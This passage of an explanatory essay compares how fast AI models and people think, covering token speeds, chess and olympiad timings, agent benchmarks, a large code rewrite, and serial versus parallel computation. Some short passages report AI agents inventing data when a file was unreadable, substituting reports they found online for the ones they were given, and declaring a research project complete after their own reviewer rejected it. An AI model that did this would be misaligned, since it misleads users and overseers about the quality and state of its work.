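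The leading models are much faster than GPT-4 was in its first weeks. GPT-6 Astra writes 5 to 9 times as many tokens a second, and Claude Opus 5.5 about 12 times as many. But GPT-4 was unusually slow at that point. Within a few months it had sped up by almost half, to about 12 tokens a second, and Erdil later calculated that 61 tokens a second would have been a good-value speed for it on H100 chips. GPT-6 Astra is only about twice as fast as GPT-3.5, which already wrote 27 tokens a second in April 2023.

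Most of the increase also seems to have come early. Large models normally ran at around 50 tokens a second when Erdil wrote about clock speeds in 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, ran at 49.6 to 54.1 tokens a second on the three services that Artificial Analysis found fastest. LLM Stats measured its successor, Opus 4.7, at about 42, and says OpenAI reported the same speed per token for GPT-5.5 as for GPT-5.4. Opus 5 ran at 53. Only Opus 5.5, at 97, was clearly above this range, and that figure comes from a different site.

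Chips and software improved a great deal over the same period, so something must have offset the gains. Larger models are the obvious explanation, but OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't check this directly. The evidence from open models is mixed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about nine times as many weights as GPT-3, but for each token it uses less than a third as many as GPT-3 did. It therefore does less arithmetic per token than GPT-3 but needs more memory and more chips.

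Speed has risen more at a fixed level of ability than among the leading models. The small open model gpt-oss-120b outperforms the original GPT-4 on most tests and writes 358 tokens a second, more than 40 times as many as GPT-4 did in April 2023, while the speed of the leading models rose 5- to 12-fold. Developers gave up the rest of the possible speedup to run more capable models, which do more work for each token. Customers accepted speeds of around 50 tokens a second because that is already faster than they can read.

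The first human-level AI will be a leading model of its day, so the slower trend applies to it. If its developers follow the same habits, it will start at 50 to 100 tokens a second in normal service, about 6 to 12 times the speed of inner speech. Models of the same ability could then get much faster within a few years, as they did after GPT-4.

### What counting tokens misses

The conversion from tokens to words is uncertain because code and technical terms break into more tokens than ordinary English does. At two tokens per word, 80 tokens a second is 2,400 words a minute, which is about 6 times the speed of inner speech instead of 9.5 times.

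A larger error comes from how much a model writes. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra begins its answer after about 3 seconds at its lowest effort setting and about 200 seconds at its highest. It writes at nearly the same speed at both settings, and the longer delay is mostly due to extra reasoning tokens. In 200 seconds it can write about 9,000 tokens, or 6,750 words. A person would need 18 minutes for that many words at Korba's clipped rate, but 96 seconds at his expanded rate. If the person's thoughts skip most of what the model spells out, the person could finish first.

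Artificial Analysis seems to have drawn a similar lesson. An earlier version of its leaderboard gave speed in tokens per second, while a later version gives it in minutes per task.

Much of human thinking doesn't use words. Psychologists have studied this by giving people beepers that go off at random and asking what was in their minds just before the beep. In a 1987 study of students, 51% of the samples contained some inner monologue. Russell Hurlburt and colleagues, who train people to describe such moments and then interview them in detail, found inner speech in only about 26% of samples. According to *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space*, Hurlburt's method gives lower figures partly because ordinary questionnaires make people describe their experience in words, which puts them in a verbal frame of mind and leads them to overestimate their inner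 speech.

The rest of Hurlburt's samples included images, feelings, sensations and what he calls unsymbolised thinking, in which a person has a definite thought without words or pictures. Some researchers doubt that this exists. But words and images can certainly mix, as when someone thinks "I'd like" and then pictures a hamburger.

People also vary enormously in how often they use inner speech, from about zero to nearly 100% of moments in Hurlburt's work. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2023) proposed the name *anendophasia* for the lack of an inner voice. In their studies, people who reported little inner speech did worse on a test of verbal memory, but they could still think. Measuring thinking speed in words of inner speech per minute would give someone with no inner voice a speed of zero.

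The sampling results also suggest that 380 words a minute is high for an average. If people talk to themselves only 26% of the time, they average about 100 words a minute over the whole day, and a model at 80 tokens a second would be 36 times as fast. But that calculation leaves out thinking done without words, such as when an engineer pictures how two parts fit together. Models also do some work that doesn't appear in their text, in the computation behind each token.

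Comparisons of writing speed also leave out reading, where models have a far larger lead. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 4.5 took 0.94 seconds to begin its answer on Anthropic's own service. If the prompt was 10,000 tokens long, the length Artificial Analysis uses for its price comparison, the model read 7,500 words in that time. That is about 1,600 times as fast as a person reads and about 200 times as fast as the model writes, whereas people read only about twice as fast as they speak.

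A single speed multiple therefore can't describe a job that mixes reading with reasoning. Suppose a lawyer spends nine hours reading files and one hour composing an argument. A model that reads 1,600 times as fast and composes ten times as fast would finish the reading in about 20 seconds and the argument in six minutes, making it about 95 times as fast overall. This assumes that it needs to read the files only once and doesn't need ten times as many words as the lawyer to compose the argument.

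## How long AI systems and people take over the same task

Tokens per second don't show how long a model takes to finish a task, because models write very different amounts before answering. Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Without reasoning tokens, the model took an average of 13 seconds per question and got 66% right. With an allowance of 64,000 reasoning tokens, it took 164 seconds and got 77% right. An allowance of 16,000 tokens gave the same 77% accuracy in 113 seconds.

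Timing a person and an AI on the same task avoids this problem, but the comparison is fair only if both reach about the same standard. A system that does worse work in a tenth of the time may have stopped too early.

Such comparisons also test the uneven-skills argument, which implies that by the time a machine matches people at something, it will already be faster than they are. Machines have already caught up in some fields, so this can be checked there.

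### Chess programs that needed more time than grandmasters

A commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* claimed that whenever AI had managed to do a task, it had done it far faster than humans. Erdil replied with a counterexample from chess. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Chess programs on ordinary computers reached only about 2400 to 2500 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. Kasparov was rated around 2800, and a player 300 to 400 points lower would expect to score only 9% to 15% against him. Erdil argued that these programs could have matched the top humans, but only with orders of magnitude more thinking time.

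If each doubling of thinking time added 60 points to a program's rating, closing a gap of 350 points would take almost six doublings, or nearly 60 times as much thinking time. If Kasparov spent three minutes on a move, an ordinary computer would need almost three hours to find one as good.

Erdil also thought the commenter's claim was true by definition, because people don't say AI can do a task until it beats the best humans under normal conditions. When Go programs played like strong amateurs, nobody said computers had mastered Go, though one could have called the programs very slow superhuman players.

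Another commenter objected that extra time had helped people more than machines. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and human experts used them to study the most important lines deeply. The programs examined far more positions but chose them less well, and the number of positions grows exponentially with the number of moves searched ahead. An ordinary computer of the time might have had only 16 megabytes of memory, so it could run out of it before using the extra hours. The commenter doubted that programs from before Deep Blue would have beaten people at any time limit that was the same for both sides.

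Another participant in the discussion pointed out that Erdil gave extra time only to the machine, while his critic gave it to both players. Erdil's comparison is the relevant one for calculating a speed multiple, because it measures how long each side needs to reach the same standard. But correspondence chess suggests that the multiple depends on the standard. If people gain more from extra time than programs do, a program that takes 60 times as long as a grandmaster to find a good tournament move would take more than 60 times as long to find a move that the grandmaster needed three days to find.

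On ordinary computers, this slow phase lasted less than ten years after Deep Blue. In late 2006, the program Deep Fritz, running on a PC, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik at normal tournament speed. The start of the phase is harder to date. In principle, a program that searched every line of play could have beaten anyone in 1950, but the search would have taken longer than the age of the universe. One commenter noted that for decades, faster chips alone sped up every program by orders of magnitude, so computers can now quickly do any task that they could only do slowly 20 years ago.

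Erdil accepted a weaker version of the original claim. The computation a machine needs to compete with the best people falls steeply over time, so machines may go quickly from much slower than those people to much faster.

### Olympiad problems and science questions

The slow phase for mathematics programs lasted about a year. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its program AlphaProof and a separate geometry program had solved four of that year's six problems, enough for a silver medal. The programs solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. Three days is 16 times as long as a whole session and 48 times the average of an hour and a half that contestants have per problem. People also had to translate the problems into a formal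 language before the programs could start.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental model from OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems within the contestants' time limit. AlphaProof had searched for proofs that a computer could check step by step, whereas the 2025 systems were language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language, much as a mathematician would. The speedup therefore didn't come from running AlphaProof on better chips. The 2025 times don't give a precise speed multiple, and because Deep Think explores several lines of thought at once, they don't show whether one copy reasoned faster than a contestant.

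On the GPQA science questions, the first model to outscore experts was also faster than them. People with doctorates in the relevant field get about 70% of the Diamond questions right. In Epoch AI's tests, the first model to do better was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, which got 76% in an average of 53 seconds per question. In the GPQA paper, skilled people from other fields spent over half an hour on each question, with full internet access, and still got most of them wrong. An expert who needed only five minutes would have taken almost six times as long as o1. Within two months, a smaller OpenAI model, o3-mini, got 74% in 19 seconds per question.

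The machines in these cases reached human level in different ways. The chess programs and AlphaProof searched through enormous numbers of possibilities, while o1 wrote out a chain of reasoning before answering. Multiple-choice questions also favour a system that already knows a great deal, because people spent much of their half hour looking things up. One commenter on Erdil's post expected search to slow machines down again, saying that future AIs that use it to improve their answers could be slower than people on very hard tasks but still faster on easy ones.

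### How much time fewer mistakes cost

Epoch AI also measured how accuracy trades off against speed across models. It compared 237 test runs on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 (hard problems from mathematics competitions) and a set of practice papers for the AIME, an American qualifying exam for the olympiad. On each benchmark it looked at the models that no other model beat on both speed and accuracy. The table shows results for some of these models on GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score 25%.

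| Model | Seconds per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 1.1 | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) | 6.1 | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 10.1 | 67% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (January 2025) | 18.5 | 74% |
| Grok-3 mini, low effort (April 2025) | 23.6 | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 61.2 | 84% |

Among the best models, those with half the error rate took 6.0 times as long on GPQA Diamond, 2.8 times as long on the AIME exams and 1.7 times as long on MATH Level 5. Halving the error rate three times, from 16% to 2%, would therefore take about 5 times as long at the MATH rate, 22 times at the AIME rate and 216 times at the GPQA rate. A 216-fold increase from Gemini 2.5 Pro's 61 seconds would be 3.7 hours per question.

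These rates are best read as the extra running time that greater accuracy required among the models available by May 2025. The developers of the first human-level AI will also face a tradeoff between time and accuracy among the models possible at that point. The rates aren't a forecast, because newer models can be both faster and more accurate. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 took 16 seconds per question to get 42% right, while GPT-4.1 took 10 seconds to get 67%. The running times are also somewhat noisy, since Epoch AI ran the tests on different dates and providers change how fast they serve a model.

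Erdil described the same kind of tradeoff in the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He argued that a system can produce random tokens extremely quickly, but each token takes longer as developers demand better ones. Systems that handle broader and more complex tasks also tend to have lower serial speed. If GPT-4 thinks faster than a person because it writes faster, he argued, then a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4, and he saw no use in such a ranking. His underlying concern was that people use the speed of AI to argue that it will accelerate history, which takes much more than doing simple things quickly.

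Matthew Barnett, who has worked with Erdil, applied this reasoning to future systems and saw no fundamental reason why the best balance between speed and quality should make AIs much faster than people. Many users had already chosen GPT-4 over the faster GPT-3.5. For work such as running a company, he expected people to pay for better decisions and accept the wait. He guessed that AIs doing the most complex and economically important tasks would end up within a factor of 10 to 100 of human speed, though he called this speculative. For some very important decisions, an AI might take longer than a person.

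A critic replied that AIs would need to think far faster than that to design and build things quickly enough for an economy that doubles in size every few weeks. This may be right, but it applies to a period long after the first human-level AI arrives.

A commenter made a more relevant reply, proposing to compare speeds on the hardest tasks that both people and machines can do. The commenter estimated that language models in 2024 were 10 to 100 times as fast as people on tasks both could do. A language model that became able to do research on its own would probably have a similar advantage, unless that ability depended on extensive search.

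A system 50 times as fast as a person would fit both Barnett's guess and his critic's estimate, so the two sides are closer than they sound. They disagree about whether the first systems to reach human level will still be faster than people, as they were on the GPQA questions, or whether developers will have to give up all of that speed advantage to get there, as they did with AlphaProof.

### People and agents against the clock

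Jobs usually take longer than exam questions and involve more than writing an answer. An *agent* is a language model that can run programs, open files and work through many steps on its own. Researchers can therefore give an agent and a person the same job and time both.

In *RE-Bench* (2024), Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, gave AI agents and human experts the same seven problems in machine-learning research. When both had two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents. With 32 hours, divided between several attempts, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

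These agents were therefore faster than the experts at reaching a modest score and slower at reaching a high one, which means one set of agents can have a speed multiple above or below one, depending on the target. The models they used are long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. But the pattern matches the one in correspondence chess, where people gained more from extra time.

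Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared AI agents with people on 16 office tasks, such as analysing attendance records, designing a logo and building a web page. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and recorded the freelancers' computer activity. Four agent systems attempted the same tasks. Where both a person and an agent completed the task, the agent took 88.3% less time, making it about 8.5 times as fast.

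The agents' work was not as good, however. Some agents invented data when they couldn't read a file. One had trouble extracting figures from the company reports it was given, so it used other reports it found online. The human freelancers often did more than the task required. Two out of three made web pages that also worked on phones and tablets, while every agent designed only for laptops. The agents would probably have taken longer to match this standard, so the multiple of 8.5 is likely too high for work of equal quality.

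Larger multiples often come from looser measurements of human time. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), agents prepared audit documents in a median of 7 to 12 minutes, depending on the type of document and the model. Auditors would need an estimated 2 to 12 hours, but nobody timed them as they worked. On these figures, the agents were roughly 10 to 100 times faster, though the human hours leave out review by senior staff and the correction of mistakes.

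Using elapsed time can inflate AI's measured speed advantage even more. *Tendem* (2026), a paper about a platform that combines AI with human workers, reports that freelancers took a median of 35 hours to deliver a task, including hiring time. Those hours presumably include sleep and work for other clients. An agent that finished in ten minutes would be 210 times as fast by this measure, but most of the difference would not come from thinking speed. Elapsed time may still matter to clients with tight deadlines.

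### Failures have no finishing time

Every multiple so far leaves out the tasks that were too hard for the AI, because the AI has no finishing time to compare with a person's. The first human-level AI will be able to do most of those tasks, and it may be slowest on them.

There is some evidence that AI agents take longer on the runs they do badly on. *BIABench* (2026) tested six agents on analysing biological images. Runs that scored below 0.1 took a median of 21 minutes, while runs that scored at least 0.5 took a median of 10. Counting only the high-scoring runs would therefore leave out runs that typically took about twice as long. Among runs of the same task, longer runs scored no better or worse on average. The most likely explanation is that harder tasks take agents longer and agents fail at them more often.

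Failures also reduce the time that AI saves in practice. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected tasks that take an experienced professional seven hours on average, drawn from 44 occupations. Other professionals then compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

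Suppose a model took ten minutes to do a task that takes an expert seven hours, making it 42 times as fast. If the expert then spent an hour checking the result, and did the whole task herself in the 52.4% of cases where the model fell short, the average task would take about 4.8 hours, a speedup of less than 1.5 times. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled several arrangements of this kind and found that models could save experts time, but the savings depended on the model's success rate as well as its speed.

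An agent might succeed more often if it worked for longer, but it would lose some of its speed advantage. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents had to write tasks of a suitable difficulty for training another model. Raising one agent's time limit from 45 minutes to three hours increased its score from 0.184 to 0.541. The extra time helped because the agent had to run the other model on a draft task to learn how hard it was, then adjust the draft.

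In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, agents scored 9.7 points lower when they had half the usual time. But extra time helped less as a run went on. On two of the tasks, scores rose by about nine points in the second quarter and by only two in the last. If people keep improving their work for longer than agents do, as they did in *RE-Bench*, agents' speed multiple would be much lower on a task that takes people weeks than on one that takes people an afternoon.

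Agents don't always use the time they have. Claude Opus 5.5 often stopped after about an hour on the aircraft design task in *OWE-Bench*, though it had four. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects by agents. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper again. The other tried six approaches in its first 14 hours, all of which failed, and didn't change its approach again in the remaining 110 hours.

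The researchers suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in a given time because they learn from text written by people, who work at a different pace. Whatever the cause, a short run can mean that an agent gave up early, in which case its running time is a poor guide to how long it would need to do the job well.

### What a time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's *time horizon*, a widely quoted measure of AI progress. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Because it is given in hours, people can easily mistake it for a measure of the model's speed.

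A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon would be the same whether the model took four minutes or four hours, because METR uses human time to measure a task's difficulty.

A model's horizon can grow while its speed multiple falls. Suppose the hardest tasks a new model can do take people twice as long as the old model's hardest tasks, but take the model ten times as long. The horizon has doubled, but the speed multiple on the hardest tasks has fallen to a fifth of what it was. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to publish the models' running times alongside the human times for each task.

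### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

A programming project from May 2026 shows how hard it can be to work out an AI's speed from what it achieves. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

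The original program had 535,496 lines of code. The translation took 11 days. Sumner supervised about 50 automated workflows, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. He estimated that three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the copies wrote the first draft in about two days, then spent about 12 hours fixing the errors that stopped it from compiling. At their peak they wrote 1,300 lines a minute between them, a rate that would have covered the whole program in seven hours. Most of the 11 days went on making the new version pass Bun's tests and cleaning it up. Sumner's team later found and fixed 19 new faults, so the work was not quite finished on the eleventh day.

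In calendar time, the project went about 33 times as fast as it would have with Sumner's three engineers. That number reflects the speed of each copy, the number of copies and their work through the night. Sumner's figures aren't enough to separate these effects, but they allow a rough estimate of how many copies were writing at once. The copies wrote 690 million tokens in total. If each wrote 50 to 100 tokens a second, the usual range for leading models, they spent 1,900 to 3,800 hours writing between them. On average, only 7 to 15 copies would then have been writing at any given moment.

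Three engineers work about 6,240 hours in a year. On this estimate, an hour of writing by one copy replaced only 1.6 to 3.3 hours of an engineer's time. If all 64 copies were occupied for the full 11 days, including time spent waiting for other programs, they took almost 17,000 hours in total, and each worked at less than half the speed of an engineer. These comparisons all depend on Sumner's guess of one year, which nobody can check.

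Bun was also unusually easy to divide among many copies. Different copies could translate its 1,448 files at the same time, using instructions that Sumner and Claude had prepared. The tests contained over a million checks, so the copies could find out for themselves whether their code worked. On a job where each step depended on the one before, most of the 64 copies would have had nothing to do.

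## One fast mind or many slower copies: what each can do

Suppose a company's hardware can run 125 copies of a human-level AI at 5 times human speed. Under Steinhardt's rule for trading copies against speed, the same hardware could instead run one copy at 125 times human speed. The 125 copies do five times as much total work as the one fast copy, but a single project can keep them all busy only if it splits into parts that can be done at the same time.

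The table shows how long each option takes to finish a project that would take one person 625 weeks, or about 12 years.

| Share of the project whose steps must follow one another | 125 copies at 5 times human speed | One copy at 125 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 week | 5 weeks |
| 3.2% | 5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 10% | 13.4 weeks | 5 weeks |
| All | 125 weeks | 5 weeks |

The figures for the 125 copies follow from a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If *s* workers share a fraction *p* of a job and one worker does the rest alone, the job goes faster by a factor of

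1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 90% of the project can be split among copies, 125 slow copies finish it only 9.3 times as fast as one would, and no number of them could finish it more than ten times as fast. The single fast copy is 25 times as fast as a slow one, so it finishes first whenever more than about 3% of the project must be done in sequence. With the conventional software that SemiAnalysis measured, where one copy running ten times as fast replaces about 300 slow ones, the threshold rises to about 10%.

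### Work that extra hands can't speed up

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with Sudoku. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at the same time. In a hard puzzle, each blank depends on the others, so the solver has to work through a long chain of deductions. Adding solvers therefore speeds up a stack of easy puzzles but not a single hard one, even if both take the same total work.

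A pattern called Rule 110 is a more exact example. It starts with a row of black and white cells. Eight fixed rules determine the colour of each cell in the next row from the colours of the cell above it and that cell's two neighbours. Filling in 1,000 rows of 1,000 cells takes one person a million steps. A thousand people can each fill in one cell per row and finish in a thousand steps. A million people would take just as long, because nobody can fill in row 500 until row 499 is finished. Rule 110 can carry out any computation, so a general way to skip rows would also be a shortcut for a huge range of other problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such shortcut exists, though nobody has proved it.

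Some tasks that look sequential can be divided among many workers. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups a thousand times. A person watching has to follow all thousand swaps. But if 500 people had a list of the swaps, each could work out the combined effect of two consecutive swaps. They could then keep combining neighbouring results in pairs, and would have the answer after ten rounds. Extra copies of an AI can speed up a task like this if they can pass results to one another.

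Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if a network of simple logic circuits can solve it with reasonably few components and a number of layers that grows far more slowly than the input's size, roughly like a power of that size's logarithm. They call every other problem *inherently serial*. Under this definition, the cups problem is parallel and Rule 110 is almost certainly serial.

### What a model can do without writing anything down

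Nearly all leading language models are *transformers*, networks that pass text through a fixed number of layers. One forward pass can therefore do only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the input is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, if certain widely accepted conjectures are true, a transformer that answers immediately can't track shuffled cups through an arbitrarily long list of swaps, or work out whether any given network of one-way streets connects two places. Adding layers would let it handle longer inputs, but not inputs of every length.

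Writing out intermediate steps removes this limit, because each token stores a result that the next pass can use. Merrill and Sabharwal show that how much the transformer gains depends on the number of steps. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so that a million-token input gets about 20 steps, the transformer gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of states, including the cups. If it can grow as some power of the input's length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as some power of that length. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), proofs of such results usually have the transformer imitate a simple computer, using the tokens as memory.

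Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer that writes *T* intermediate steps can compute the result of any circuit with *T* logic gates. They also trained transformers on four tasks. One was adding numbers and keeping the remainder, which splits up easily. The others were combining rearrangements of objects (as in the cup problem), repeatedly squaring a number, and computing the output of a logic circuit. A few layers were enough for these three tasks when the transformers wrote intermediate steps, but without those steps they needed a great many layers or failed.

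These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. They also concern arbitrarily long inputs, and a large model may get through much of a real problem in one pass. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates how long people need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing without written reasoning. The figure rose from about 0.05 seconds for GPT-3 in 2020 to about three minutes for GPT-5.5 in 2026, though the plausible range for GPT-5.5 is 0.8 to 62 minutes. For longer tasks, models still have to write out their reasoning, so how fast one copy generates tokens limits how fast it can think the problem through.

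### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues' *serial scaling hypothesis* is that many important problems in reasoning, decision-making and the simulation of physical systems are inherently serial. If it is true, more parallel computation alone won't solve these problems, and AI systems will need to do more steps in sequence.

Their theoretical evidence is that billiard balls bouncing off one another can in principle carry out any computation, so predicting where many colliding objects will end up is as hard to shortcut as Rule 110. They also cite other researchers' experiments. In a test with a simulated humanoid robot, a network with eight layers of 256 units outperformed one with four layers of 4,096 units, which was far larger but did half as many steps in sequence. A program for the board game Hex improved when it searched more positions, but this is weaker evidence because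 computers can search many positions at once.

Diffusion models such as Mercury 2 revise their answers repeatedly. Liu and colleagues also proved that if the network doing the revising has a fixed number of layers, even unlimited revisions don't let it solve inherently serial problems. The proof covers well-trained models and answers of a fixed size, so the limit might not apply to a diffusion model that wrote out its reasoning block by block.

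The hypothesis concerns the hardest cases of each problem. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most practical cases, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. For example, an engineer can work out whether a bridge will stand without calculating the position of every atom. The theory therefore shows that a fast copy can do some things that many slow copies can't, but not how much of a researcher's work consists of such things.

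### One long chain of reasoning against many short ones

Researchers have compared the two approaches by giving a model a fixed number of tokens per problem. They either let one copy use all the tokens in a single chain of reasoning or divide them among several copies that work independently. With several copies, they often choose the final answer by majority vote.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) presents a puzzle in which one long chain of reasoning has an overwhelming advantage over many short ones. The model is given a shuffled list of the links in two separate paths, along with the starting point of one path, and has to pick which of two endpoints belongs to that path. If each path has 100 links and the model looks up one point at a time, 99 look-ups always find the answer. With 49 or fewer, the model can do no better than chance, and neither can a vote among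 a million copies that each stop after 49 look-ups.

In a harder version with many junctions, the number of short chains needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested this version on transformers they had trained and on an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights. For both, making up for a slightly shorter chain could require a very large number of extra chains. But the copies in these tests could not communicate. If they could pool what they found, they could each look up different links and join the pieces, as with the cups.

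Long chains also did better in several tests with more ordinary problems. *L1* (2025) tested small models trained to control how long they reasoned about mathematics problems. At the same token budget, voting was "almost always worse" than a longer chain, though it improved on a single short answer, in some cases by more than 10%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on carrying out a long series of steps. Voting at every step helped slightly, but much less than spending the same tokens on reasoning. This kind of work needs very high reliability because a small error at one step can ruin all the later ones.

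*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) makes the same comparison for competitive programming. With 160,000 tokens per problem, a model that repeatedly checked and revised its program scored about 0.49, compared with about 0.45 for separate attempts. The separate attempts would finish sooner. At 80 tokens a second, one copy needs 33 minutes to write 160,000 tokens, while four copies writing 40,000 each need just over eight. A single copy running four times as fast would get the higher score in the same time. The best results came from combining the two methods, with up to 16 copies each checking and revising 16 times, but this took as many as 7.6 million tokens.

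Letting the copies work together doesn't necessarily help. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares single models with five kinds of team, including teams that debated and teams that divided a question into parts. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as a film's director and then the director's birthplace. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, one copy did as well as the teams or better, except when the researchers made it harder for the single copy to use the text it was given.

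### When separate attempts do better

A chain of reasoning can also be too long. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes two ways of making a model continue past its usual stopping point, both of which could make its answers worse. With 16,000 tokens per problem, separate chains were about 22% more accurate than one method and 47% more accurate than the other. The models in *L1* had learned to use a longer budget, while these models were only told to continue, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

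*ParaThinker* (2025) reports that one small model stopped getting more accurate on the AIME mathematics exam when a single line of reasoning passed about 32,000 tokens. A version trained to write several lines of reasoning and combine them continued to improve beyond that length. With a model of 1.5 billion weights, combining them this way was on average 4.3% more accurate than taking a majority vote, and with a model of 7 billion it was 2.0% more accurate.

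In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the methods on four kinds of task. The table gives their results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a low-cost model. For mathematics and programming, "several drafts" means the model wrote three answers and picked one. For the other tasks, it drafted several plans and carried out only one. The last column shows how a much stronger model did with a single attempt.

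| Task | Flash, one attempt | Flash, several drafts | Flash, reviewing its own work | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 76.7% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Competitive programming | 99.0% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Tasks in everyday apps | 48.7% | 50.6% | 34.4% | 92.5% |
| Tasks at a computer's command line | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 43.3% |

Writing several drafts beat self-review in mathematics by only four problems out of 60. It also cost almost twice as much, at 17.6 cents per problem compared with 9.6 cents, although both methods had the same spending limit. Claude Opus 5.5 got more problems right in one attempt for 10.3 cents, so in this case it was better to spend the money on a more capable model than on more copies.

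Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right. Across the five low-cost models that Yang and colleagues tested, 376 of 500 submissions were correct when the model chose among its own three programs. Choosing the program that passed the most of the examples supplied with the problem raised that to 453. Much of the difference arose because the models sometimes failed to return a usable choice.

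The kind of task matters for more capable models too. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Separate attempts helped most with questions that need only an answer, and least with tasks in which the model works in a computer environment that keeps the changes it makes. In such an environment, a model can try something and build on the result, whereas a new attempt has to start again. Most research and engineering is closer to working in such an environment than to answering a question.

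*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) presents a simple mathematical model of when voting beats longer thinking. In its example, a copy with a basic budget gets 16% of problems wrong, and unlimited thinking would reduce this to 8%. On some fraction of problems, all the copies succeed or fail together, and on the rest their errors are independent. A large enough vote corrects the independent errors but none of the shared ones. If that fraction is half, voting can't reduce errors below 8% either. Voting therefore beats longer thinking only when the fraction is below about half. Copies of one AI have the same training and weights, so they probably share more mistakes than a team of people would.

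Problems that the model rarely solves also require a very large number of separate attempts, as *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, 69 attempts give an even chance of at least one success. If one in 10,000 succeeds, the same chance requires about 6,900. The hardest human work will probably be difficult for the first human-level AI, so extra copies will be of little use on many such problems unless they can build on one another's progress.

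### More researchers or faster researchers

Economists have tried to describe how much each extra researcher adds when people work in parallel. In Charles Jones's growth models, research output rises with the number of researchers raised to a power, λ, between zero and one. The power is usually below one because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce only ten times as much.

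This gives another way to compare the two uses of the hardware. Suppose that AIs do all the research and that a researcher who thinks twice as fast produces twice as much. The output of *N* copies running at *s* times human speed is then proportional to *s* × *N*^λ. A single copy at 125 times human speed produces 125 times as much as one person. If λ is 0.5, 125 copies at 5 times human speed produce less than that, only 56 times as much as one person. If λ is 0.75, they produce more, 187 times as much.

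The two options are equal when λ is two thirds, whatever the size of the trade, because Steinhardt's rule exchanges *k*³ copies for one that is *k*² times as fast. If it instead takes 300 copies to get one that is ten times as fast, the options are equal when λ is about 0.4. Economists have found λ hard to measure because the number of researchers has grown while discoveries may have become harder to make, and the two effects are difficult to separate. A value for human researchers might not apply to AIs, because copies of one model may duplicate more work than people do but can also share notes instantly.

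The formula leaves out equipment. Thinking speed and the number of copies both matter less once experiments limit the rate of progress, as they do in *AI 2027*.

### Waiting for experiments and people

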